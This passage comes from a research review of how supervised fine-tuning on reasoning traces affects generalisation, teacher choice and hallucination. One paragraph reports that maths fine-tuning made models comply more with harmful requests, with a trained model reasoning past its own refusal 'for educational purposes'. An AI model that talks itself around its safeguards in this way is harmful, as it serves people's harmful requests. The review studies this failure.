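Errors also do more harm when a task requires an exact result. In Countdown, the model has to combine three or four given numbers with arithmetic to hit a target exactly. Chandra and colleagues found that three student models scored 34–38% after training on 7,131 traces with right answers, but only 16–21% after training on the same number with wrong answers.

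### Sound traces from the wrong teacher

Human solutions should have an advantage in these experiments, because people wrote and checked them. Chandra and colleagues found that students learned less from them than from Gemma's traces, including the ones with wrong answers. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems and MBPP a set of short Python programming tasks:

| Test and student | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
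|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP, Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |

Each figure is the highest test accuracy the model reached at any point in training, which overstates the performance of runs whose scores fluctuate. On MATH, 2 percentage points is ten problems, so the gap between wrong-answer traces and human solutions is small. The gaps on GSM8K are much larger, although each training set contained only 594 examples.

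Chandra and colleagues think the human solutions were too different from what the student models already wrote. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B had an average loss per token of 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 on right-answer traces, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 42% and 57%. To test the idea, they had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Training on the paraphrases raised the 2B student's score from 17% to 20% and the 9B student's from 30% to 37%, which was the 9B student's best result with any of the datasets.

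This is good evidence that wording matters, because the paraphrases were supposed to leave the mathematics unchanged. But they were only slightly easier for the student to predict. Its perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) fell from 3.996 to 3.873. That is a small drop compared with the larger student's 7-point gain, so the paraphrases may also have made the solutions clearer in ways that perplexity doesn't capture.

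If familiar text were always better, developers could choose a teacher by checking whose traces the student predicts most easily. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found a case where this would pick the wrong one. They gave about 500,000 maths problems to DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, and to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They kept only traces with correct answers and trained four students on each teacher's solutions. The training loss settled at about 0.2–0.3 on DeepSeek's traces and about 0.6 on those from gpt-oss, yet every student did better with gpt-oss as its teacher:

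| Student | Average of five maths tests, DeepSeek teacher | Average of five maths tests, gpt-oss teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Li and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the gap. One was too little training, but training two of the students for longer, up to 4,500 steps, didn't close it. The other was that DeepSeek's students, which learned from longer traces, might have reached the token limit before answering. Raising the limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens for the three students that could use it didn't close the gap either.

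The average loss was misleading because most tokens are easy to predict. After Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek's traces, about 75% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1, meaning the student gave them a probability above 90%. Most of the remaining loss came from words that mark a turn in the reasoning. These words differed between the teachers, and included "Perhaps" and "Another" in DeepSeek's traces and "Thus" and "yields" in those from gpt-oss.

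A step-by-step classification of the traces showed a similar contrast. DeepSeek often started on a new idea before getting far with the last one, while gpt-oss followed longer chains of deduction. Students picked up their teacher's habit, and those trained on DeepSeek's traces often got stuck in side branches. Li and colleagues also deleted random steps from the traces and retrained the students. This severely hurt the students trained on gpt-oss traces but had very little effect on those trained on DeepSeek's, as one would expect if many of DeepSeek's steps were redundant.

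They then removed the DeepSeek traces that branched most often. Training on the smaller dataset improved results by up to 5.1 percentage points on AIME25, the 2025 edition of the competition behind AIME24, and by 3.6 points on average across the five tests. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so the best-case gain of 5.1 points is about one and a half more correct answers per run. Still, the students improved even though every answer in the removed data was correct.

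These results contradict Chandra and colleagues less than they seem to, because average loss doesn't separate two sources of difficulty. Human solutions can be hard to predict because of wording unrelated to the mathematics, and paraphrasing removes some of that difficulty. The gpt-oss traces were hard to predict partly because they contained more steps that advance the reasoning.

### Would a driving model tolerate the same errors?

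The experiments with damaged traces used mathematics, code and general knowledge, and scored the student on its final answer, so a student could succeed even if it had learned some bad steps. A driving model that is supposed to explain itself must also learn to give the right cause for its actions. If a label attributes braking to a cyclist when the cause was a traffic light, the model is trained on the wrong explanation, even if it drives well.

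A single error can also do more harm in a driving trace, because the trace is short. A wrong maths solution may contain hundreds of valid steps and only one mistake. An Alpamayo trace has about 40 tokens and usually gives one or two causes, so one wrong cause can spoil the whole explanation. In this respect driving is closer to Countdown, where wrong-answer traces were much less useful than right ones.

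Systematic errors in the labels can do more harm than random ones. Suppose that in queues at traffic lights, one label in ten names the red light when it should name the stopped car. If these mistakes are random, a model that matches the labels will still name the stopped car nine times out of ten. But if GPT-5 makes the mistake whenever the stopped car is partly hidden, the trained model can learn this as a rule and will be wrong in nearly all such scenes. Automatic labels are more likely to have systematic errors, because one model writes most of them and tends to repeat its mistakes in similar scenes.

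In *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA argues that automatic labels can be useful without a perfect causal score, because human labels are noisy too, several causes may be reasonable, and models trained on the automatic traces already outperformed models trained without reasoning. This is a fair defence of using the labels to improve driving, but a much weaker defence of the explanations, because the paths in the training data come from recorded driving and remain correct even when the text beside them is wrong. A model could therefore learn to drive better while learning to give the wrong reasons.

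Repeating Chandra and colleagues' experiment with driving data would separate the two effects. Researchers could keep the recorded paths unchanged, replace the true cause with another visible object in 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the traces, and measure path accuracy and cause accuracy separately. If the paths stayed accurate while the named causes got worse, good driving would not be evidence that a model had learned the right reasons.

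## Whether copied reasoning carries over to new problems

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on two tasks, then tested it on versions with different rules or a different appearance. More SFT made the model worse on the changed tasks, while RL made it better. The paper's title became a slogan, and its finding fits NVIDIA's complaint that SFT leads a model to memorise common patterns of reasoning. Later studies got SFT to generalise much better, mostly by changing the data or training for longer.

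### A card game and a walk through a city

In GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and has to combine their values, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt states the rule each time. For a king, a 4, a 3 and a 2, one solution under the training rule is 10 × 3 − 4 − 2. Under the test rule, the same expression becomes 13 × 3 − 4 − 2, which equals 33, and a correct answer is 13 + 4 × 2 + 3. A model that reads the rule can adapt, but one that has learned that a king is always 10 will keep giving answers that count it as 10.

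In V-IRL, the model follows written walking directions through real streets, choosing one move at a time. In training it turns by compass direction, such as "northeast". In the test it has to use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". Both V-IRL and the card task have a text version and a version with images. For the image versions, Chu and colleagues also ran tests that changed the appearance but kept the rules. In the card task, they trained the model on black suits and tested it on red ones. In V-IRL, they trained it on routes in New York and tested it on routes in other cities.

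They gave some SFT to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta that accepts images. From there they continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal computation for both:

| What changed in the test | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
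| Directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour, images | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City, images | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The card rows give the share of hands solved, and the two direction rows give the share of individual moves that were correct. RL did better in every row, but it gained only 3 or 4 percentage points on the new card values and still failed about 85% of the hands. The score on directions fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, which is lower than a model that had forgotten how to navigate and picked turns at random should get. This suggests that the model kept answering with compass directions, which the test doesn't accept.

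Unlike the SFT model, the RL model received feedback from a checking program on each answer during training and could try again. With one round of checking, RL improved the score on new card values by only 0.48 percentage points, compared with 5.99 points for ten rounds.

Every successful RL run also began with SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original model on the text version of the card game, all the runs failed, because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the program couldn't extract an answer to reward. RL also failed when the model had been through too much SFT and kept applying the training rule. The experiment therefore compares two ways of continuing after a moderate amount of SFT. It also provides little evidence about copied reasoning, because the demonstrations had no long reasoning traces, as Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking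 Generalization in Reasoning SFT*.

Huan and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in models trained on maths, according to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025). Models trained with RL also improved on other tasks, including ones that need little reasoning, while models trained with SFT often got worse at the low-reasoning tasks. RL also left the models closer to their original behaviour than SFT did.

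### A prompt that never changed

Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure that Chu and colleagues had found and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The training prompts always used the names "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the four moves, but some of the test prompts used new names, for example the numbers 1 to 4. After SFT on correct moves without reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the puzzles with the original names and none with new ones.

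To find out whether the model had lost the skill or was ignoring the instruction, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" test. They prompted the model to use numbers, but the program accepted only the original words. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play Sokoban and was ignoring the new names. Early in training the models mostly used the names in the prompt, but they stopped as training continued. This is unsurprising, because an instruction that is the same in every training example doesn't help predict the answer, so the model can reach a low SFT loss without using it.

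Lin and colleagues then varied the prompts. In each Sokoban example they replaced the names of the moves with four random words and explained what they meant. In the card game they trained with several different values for the face cards. They also tried replacing the bare answers with reasoning traces, with and without varied prompts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Sokoban, moves named with random symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, J = Q = K = 5 | Cards, J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
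|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 19% | 23% | 6% | 0% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 84% | 9% | 71% | 7% | 1% |
| Traces | 22% | 28% | 90% | 86% | 26% |
| Traces, varied prompts | 100% | 40% | 93% | 89% | 29% |
| RL after brief SFT | 55% | 10% | 80% | 80% | 22% |

In Sokoban, varied prompts largely solved the problem of new names but did not help with harder puzzles. Reasoning traces did help with those, and using both gave the best results.

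Lin and colleagues' figures for the card game don't support their claim that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. On the rule that Chu and colleagues tested, where face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts raised Qwen's score from 6% to 7% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 0% to 6%. Llama had been ignoring the rule, since it solved 68% of the hands in the card game's fake test, but correcting that habit wasn't enough. The test also requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never appear in training. Reasoning traces raised Qwen's score to 86% even with a fixed prompt, perhaps because they let the model do the unfamiliar arithmetic one step at a time. In the card game, the lack of these traces therefore explains more of SFT's failure than the fixed prompt does.

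The study's evidence that SFT outperforms RL is weaker. The SFT traces came from a copy of Qwen3-8B that Lin and colleagues had already trained on each task with RL. They also chose which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to report by its average score on the tests themselves, which somewhat inflates all the scores. In Sokoban, their RL gave full reward only for the move a search program had chosen, so the model could lose reward for an equally good move. The RL baseline for Llama was especially weak, solving 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles compared with 99% after SFT on traces with varied prompts. With five cards, though, Llama did better after RL (37%) than after the best SFT (23%).

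### Scores that fall before they rise

The fixed prompt can't explain why training on maths should make a model worse at other subjects. Ren and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model, on 20,480 maths problems with long traces from the larger Qwen3-32B. They kept only traces with correct answers and made eight passes over the data, or 640 updates in total. The scores below are averages over three training runs. LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

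| Test | Before training | 20 updates | 80 updates (one pass) | 640 updates (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 14.7% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 66.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8% | 40.8% | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |

After one pass, the model was much better at maths, slightly better at programming and science, and worse at following instructions. A researcher who stopped there would reach roughly the same conclusion as Huan and colleagues. After eight passes, all five scores were above their starting points. The early results looked even worse with a learning rate one-fifth as large, when one pass left LiveCodeBench at 34.4% and IFEval at 40.5%.

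The length of the answers helps explain the dip. On MMLU-Pro, the average answer grew from about 900 tokens before training to 27,300 after 20 updates, close to the limit of 32,768. Many answers must have hit the limit before reaching a conclusion, so the lower score doesn't mean that the model had lost knowledge of the subject. By the end of training, the average had fallen to 4,100 tokens.

Ren and colleagues compare a model's attempts at one geometry problem at two points in training. After 40 updates, the model derived an intractable equation, repeatedly wrote that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens before answering. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic error, found that a second method gave a different result, and went back and corrected the faulty step. At 40 updates, the model had picked up the length and tone of the expert's reasoning but could not yet use the expert's methods.

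The dip also appeared with code instead of maths as the training data, with a different teacher, and with Granite-4.1-8B, a model from IBM. Gemma 3 27B's scores moved more erratically but had improved substantially by the end. But with 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased, scores eventually fell on most tests, including maths.

### What the traces contain and who learns from them

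To separate the effect of the data from the length of training, Ren and colleagues trained models on each of four datasets with the same schedule. The first three in the table use the same maths questions. One has the full traces from Qwen3-32B, one has only the short worked solution that follows each trace, and one has human-written solutions from the NuminaMath collection. The last dataset consists of long traces for Countdown, the arithmetic game from the previous section.

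| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths, full traces | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Maths, short solutions | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Maths, human solutions | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, full traces | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

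Training on human solutions lowered every score in the table, and the scores recovered little or not at all with longer training. Ren and colleagues describe these solutions as short and uneven in quality, with missing steps. Wu and colleagues used data from the same collection when they found that ordinary SFT performed worse than training with their reweighted loss, so part of the weakness they attributed to SFT's loss probably came from the data.

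The Countdown result is the most surprising, because the traces contain no algebra, geometry or science, yet Qwen3-14B improved more on competition maths than it did when trained on short solutions to real maths problems. The model presumably carried over the procedure of trying a combination, checking it and going back. It must already have learned the mathematics needed for the new problems, and training on the traces made it search for longer and check its work. In that sense the model learned something general from imitation, but the result doesn't show that SFT can supply missing knowledge.

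Weaker models gained less from the same data. InternLM2.5-20B, which starts from a lower level despite having more parameters, improved only from 53.7% to 54.5% on MATH500 after training on Countdown. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on the full maths traces, the gains shrank with model size, from 14 billion parameters to 8 billion and 4 billion. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved marginally or got worse on every test, and kept writing very long answers. A small student may therefore copy the look of careful reasoning with little benefit.

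Transfer can also be harmful. Ren and colleagues gave 300 harmful requests to three models before and after SFT on maths. Training on full traces made the models comply much more often, while training on short solutions had a much smaller effect. In one example, the trained model began with warnings, then reasoned that it could answer "for educational purposes" and gave harmful details. A phrase-matching program found this kind of self-persuasion in 6.3% of responses from the original Qwen3-14B, 31.0% after training on short solutions and 67.3% after training on full traces. Longer reasoning has more chances to include a matching phrase, so the gap may be exaggerated. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals.

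### Giving SFT as much data as RL

In RL the model sees several attempts at each problem, while in SFT it often sees one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the methods with equal amounts of data, using Qwen2.5-7B and the 17,391 distinct maths problems in the DAPO dataset. RL using GRPO with eight attempts per problem raised the average over five maths tests from 42.7 to 50.9, and the average over twelve tests of general reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. The general tests include science, medicine, planning, booking flights and everyday physical knowledge.

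The solutions for SFT came from two models, the stronger Qwen3-14B and a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had just been trained with RL. Each model made up to 128 attempts per problem, and one correct attempt was kept, which gave about 15,000 examples per model. SFT on either set brought maths scores close to RL's, but general reasoning reached only 34.9 with Qwen3-14B's solutions and 38.7 with the RL-trained copy's. The stronger model was therefore not the better source, as in the previous section's comparisons of teachers. The best general reasoning score at this size was 40.1, from a mixture of 70% RL-trained copy examples and 30% Qwen3-14B examples.

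Hou and colleagues then matched SFT's data to RL's in stages. First they kept only the problems that the model had solved at least once during RL. This reduced the data to about 10,000 examples but improved general reasoning, possibly because problems the model cannot solve are poor training material. Next they included as many correct solutions to each problem as RL had produced, about 39,000 in all, and SFT came close to RL. Finally they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers, so that SFT and RL trained on the same number of rollouts, about 138,000. The wrong attempts improved general reasoning further, which agrees with Tian and colleagues' findings on wrong maths traces.

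| Source of the SFT data | General reasoning, about 15,000 examples | General reasoning, about 138,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained copy | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained copy, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

The 90/10 mixture scored 44.4 and RL scored 43.8. Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than RL, but the 0.6-point difference is about one standard error and could easily be due to the choice of test questions. They also trained each model only once, so the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. With Qwen3-8B-Base, RL scored 42.5 and the best SFT mixture, which drew half its data from each source, scored 42.6. These results are good evidence that SFT matched RL in this setting, but only weak evidence that it did better.

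Part of what the average measures may be the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, the original model scored 9.2%, RL raised this to 45.7%, and SFT on 15,000 examples from Qwen3-14B lowered it to 1.1%. The last score is far below chance, so the marking program probably couldn't read most of the answers. A related test, MMLU-Pro+, shows the same pattern. Without these two tests, the averages from the smaller datasets look quite different:

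| Training | All twelve tests | Ten tests, without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |

On the other ten tests, SFT on only about 15,000 examples of the 70/30 mixture almost matched RL. Some of the benefit of the larger datasets may therefore have come from teaching the model to finish with a readable answer.

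A larger dataset also means more updates, so Hou and colleagues tested whether extra training alone would have been enough. They made three passes over the 39,000 correct solutions, and in other runs they used a half, a quarter or an eighth of the full data with proportionally more passes. All of these runs led to worse general reasoning than one pass over all 138,000 rollouts.

This seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, who found repetition more useful than variety. In one experiment, a model trained on 2,500 examples eight times scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one trained on 20,000 examples once scored 46.8%, with the same number and size of updates. But Hou and colleagues' full dataset also repeats each problem about eight times, with a different attempt each time. Both results fit the idea that models benefit from revisiting a problem, and benefit more when they see a new solution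 each time. The studies also used different kinds of traces. Most of Hou and colleagues' best data came from a model closely related to the student, while Ren and colleagues' students had to learn a much longer style of reasoning from another model.

### Rare methods of solution

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they contain more of the unusual ways to solve problems. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each rollout, which produced 138 categories, such as unit conversion, symmetry and proof by contradiction. A few methods were very common and most were rare. The larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. Models trained on these datasets used rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, and got more questions right using those methods.

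The measure of coverage favours large datasets, because a method counts as covered once it appears 100 times. A method that appears 20 times in a dataset with one rollout per problem will appear about 160 times with eight, so it becomes covered even though its share of the data hasn't changed.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Hou and colleagues trained one model on rollouts that used only the more common methods and compared it with a model trained on the ordinary mix:

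| Use of rare methods | Without rare methods in training | With rare methods in training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, all answers | 455 | 550 |
| MMLU-Pro, correct answers | 40 | 108 |
| MMLU-Pro+, all answers | 431 | 589 |
| MMLU-Pro+, correct answers | 21 | 84 |

The model that had seen rare methods used them somewhat more often and much more successfully, which shows that SFT can teach a method from a small share of the examples. But rare methods may not account for most of the gain in general reasoning. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so 68 more correct answers on the full test would raise the score by only about 0.6 percentage points.

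### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues also prove a result about rare methods for a highly simplified model with a single attention layer, the component that determines which parts of the input affect the output. Each question has $K$ correct answers, each with its own method and its own clue in the text. The model starts with every clue already linked to its answer, so training only has to teach it which clues to attend to. The SFT examples use one method often and the others rarely. A new problem then contains the clue for only one method, and the model must use that method to answer correctly.

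When $K$ is large, the theorem gives these guarantees:

- After RL, the probability of a wrong answer is at most of order $1/K^3$, whichever methods the new problems require.
- After SFT, the same guarantee holds if each required method makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers to its question.
- If each required method makes up at most $1/K$ of those answers, the SFT model gives the right answer at most half the time.

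The theorem doesn't cover shares between $1/K$ and $1/\log K$. With $K = 100$ methods and the natural logarithm, these thresholds are 1% and about 22%, so SFT would be safe on a method that appears in 25% of the solutions and unreliable on one that appears in 0.5%.

This supports the general idea that SFT has trouble with methods that rarely appear in its training data, but it explains the experiments poorly. At most four methods can each make up 22% of the solutions, so with 100 methods the strong guarantee could never apply to most of them. The thresholds are also shares, and collecting eight times as many rollouts from the same source doesn't raise a rare method's expected share. It only makes the method less likely to be missing from the data.

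The theorem's assumptions also favor RL. The simplified model starts out equally likely to use each method, and RL directly increases the total probability of all the correct answers. In practice, RL can't reward a method that the model almost never tries, while an expert's demonstration could show the model that method.

### Which comparisons are still unequal

The successful SFT experiments relied on data from RL-trained models, so they don't show that developers can do without RL. Hou and colleagues took 90% of their best dataset from a model that had already been through RL, then used SFT to train a fresh copy of the same pretrained model on that dataset. When they instead used 138,000 rollouts from Qwen3-14B, the general reasoning score reached only 36.7. Lin and colleagues also took their traces from an RL-trained model. These experiments show that imitation can pass on much of what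 RL has already found.

The studies also give SFT and RL different advantages:

| Study | Starting point | What SFT learned from | How the comparison with RL was matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | The same SFT model for both | Solutions without long traces | Equal computation, but RL had feedback and retries |
| Lin and colleagues | The same model, with ten updates of SFT before RL | Traces from an RL-trained Qwen3-8B | Same tasks, with no match in computation |
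| Ren and colleagues | The same pretrained model | Traces from the larger Qwen3-32B | Same problems and number of updates |
| Hou and colleagues | The same pretrained model | Rollouts mostly from its RL-trained copy, in the best case | Same number of training rollouts |

Ren and colleagues found that SFT beat GRPO on all five of their reasoning tests, but results on general abilities were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better overall, because they didn't match total computation between the two methods and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. Their SFT model was also trained on correct solutions from a larger model, whereas the RL model had to generate its own.

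Hou and colleagues matched the number of rollouts, which leaves out the compute needed to train the teacher and sample solutions from it. For the smaller datasets, they allowed up to 128 attempts at each problem. A fair comparison of total compute would include all of this. A developer trying to train a model beyond any available teacher can't ignore it, though one who can download good traces for free may reasonably do so.

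Much of the original disagreement is due to conditions that researchers can change. SFT generalised badly when the demonstrations contained no reasoning, the prompt never varied, training stopped during the dip or the solutions were poor. It generalised much better with good traces, longer training and a capable pretrained model. RL's advantage also shrank when SFT used several solutions to each problem.

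None of these studies trained a driving model, and driving traces lack some of the features that helped here. Alpamayo's short traces leave almost no room to try an idea, reject it and check another. A driving model trained on such traces may still learn to recognise causes in unfamiliar scenes, but it can't learn from them the searching and checking habits that carried over from Countdown to competition maths.

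## How imitation produces invented facts and justifications

An expert who writes "the capital is Punta Gorda" or "I stopped for the cyclist" usually has grounds for the statement. The student model learns to produce the same sentence, but it may not have learned the fact, its input may not show the cyclist, or it may be able to predict the sentence without using much detail from the scene. In each case, it can lower its loss by learning to produce statements it has no grounds for.

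### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Researchers had long suspected that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. To find out what the model already knew, they first asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness.

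They called a fact HighlyKnown if all ten of the model's top answers were right and MaybeKnown if only some were. A fact was WeaklyKnown if no top answer was right but at least one sampled answer was, and Unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. The answer to "Where is Benedict located?" was Unknown, because the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the reference answer, Hubbard County. About 36% of the facts in their question set were Unknown.

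They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so a falling score meant the model was getting worse at using what it already knew. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5–10 passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes, the model had memorised the whole dataset, and its test accuracy was lower the more Unknown facts the data contained. Removing those facts made almost no difference to accuracy at the peak but prevented most of the later decline.

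Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same fraction for Unknown facts. For a training set split equally between the two, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned all of both.

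The damage is much clearer when the training data contains only one category of fact:

| Training facts | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, at the peak | HighlyKnown questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
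| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes of training on Unknown facts, the model got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong. MaybeKnown facts were the best training data overall, so a developer who keeps only HighlyKnown facts loses some accuracy.

### Why new facts damage old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer open models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Test accuracy peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. A control model trained only on known facts stayed stable and finished at 96%, so the new facts caused the decline, not fine-tuning in general.

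Kaplan and colleagues think that new facts interfere with old ones about similar things. To test this, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They also made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with identifier tokens. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of these places were to those of real cities. These are the results after training on 10,000 invented facts of each type:

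| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million invented facts, realistic names lowered accuracy by 39 points, while identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. If limited capacity alone had caused the drop, a million identifiers should have lowered accuracy much more.

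A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Suppose the network stores each subject as a vector $k$ and each answer as a vector $u$, and scores an answer by how strongly the stored association links the two. One training step on a new subject with answer $a$ then changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a-\bar u\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{new}},\; k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

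where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the vectors for Bergadena and Milan point in similar directions. The push from an identifier is just as strong, but little of it reaches Milan. Kaplan and colleagues use this account to predict which facts will suffer most, not how much accuracy the model will lose.

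For *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and degree subject. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about 2,000 of these people in an extra round of pretraining, kept half of those 2,000 for testing, and left out the other 1,000 people. When all the fine-tuning examples about one attribute, such as degree subject, concerned people left out of the pretraining, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people who had been included. Accuracy on real-world questions also fell, but by less.

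The model also attended less to the person's name when it began its answer. If the name has little influence on the answer, the model relies on the rest of the question, which is nearly the same for everyone, so it tends to give a typical degree subject instead of this person's.

This experiment is closer to expert reasoning than the other two because some of its training examples contained short reasoning traces. One trace goes from the fact that a person studied dentistry, to the fact that dentistry belongs to medicine, to the answer "Medicine". Training on such traces about unknown people lowered accuracy on the same task by about 26%. Accuracy also fell on other tasks, and the drop depended mostly on how similar their wording was. It was 17% for tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and 7% for tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

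A model's attention pattern can change even if the attention layers' own parameters don't, because attention depends on what the other layers pass to it. Weakened attention is therefore compatible with another of Kaplan and colleagues' results. When they froze the model's attention layers and trained only its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the training harmed known facts just as much as ordinary SFT did. Dang and colleagues found that holding the outputs of the attention layers near their original values reduced the harm, which suggests that at least some of the damage passes through those outputs.

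### Remedies for forgetting

The simplest remedies are to stop training early or remove unknown facts, but neither helps a developer who wants the model to learn those facts. Kaplan and colleagues tried self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy of it as the teacher, and then continued training on the full data with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{distill}}$$

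The first term is the usual SFT loss. The second penalises differences between the student's full set of next-token probabilities and the frozen copy's. The student can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but other changes to its predictions increase the loss.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | New facts learned | Known facts in the test, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
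| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary SFT | About 91% |
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Penalising changes to the model's parameters, instead of its outputs, worked much less well. Those methods left accuracy on known facts at 78–84%.

Self-distillation also worked on more ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 15,000 instruction-following examples and tested it on related facts. Standard SFT lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2%. An automatic judge also slightly preferred the self-distilled model's answers.

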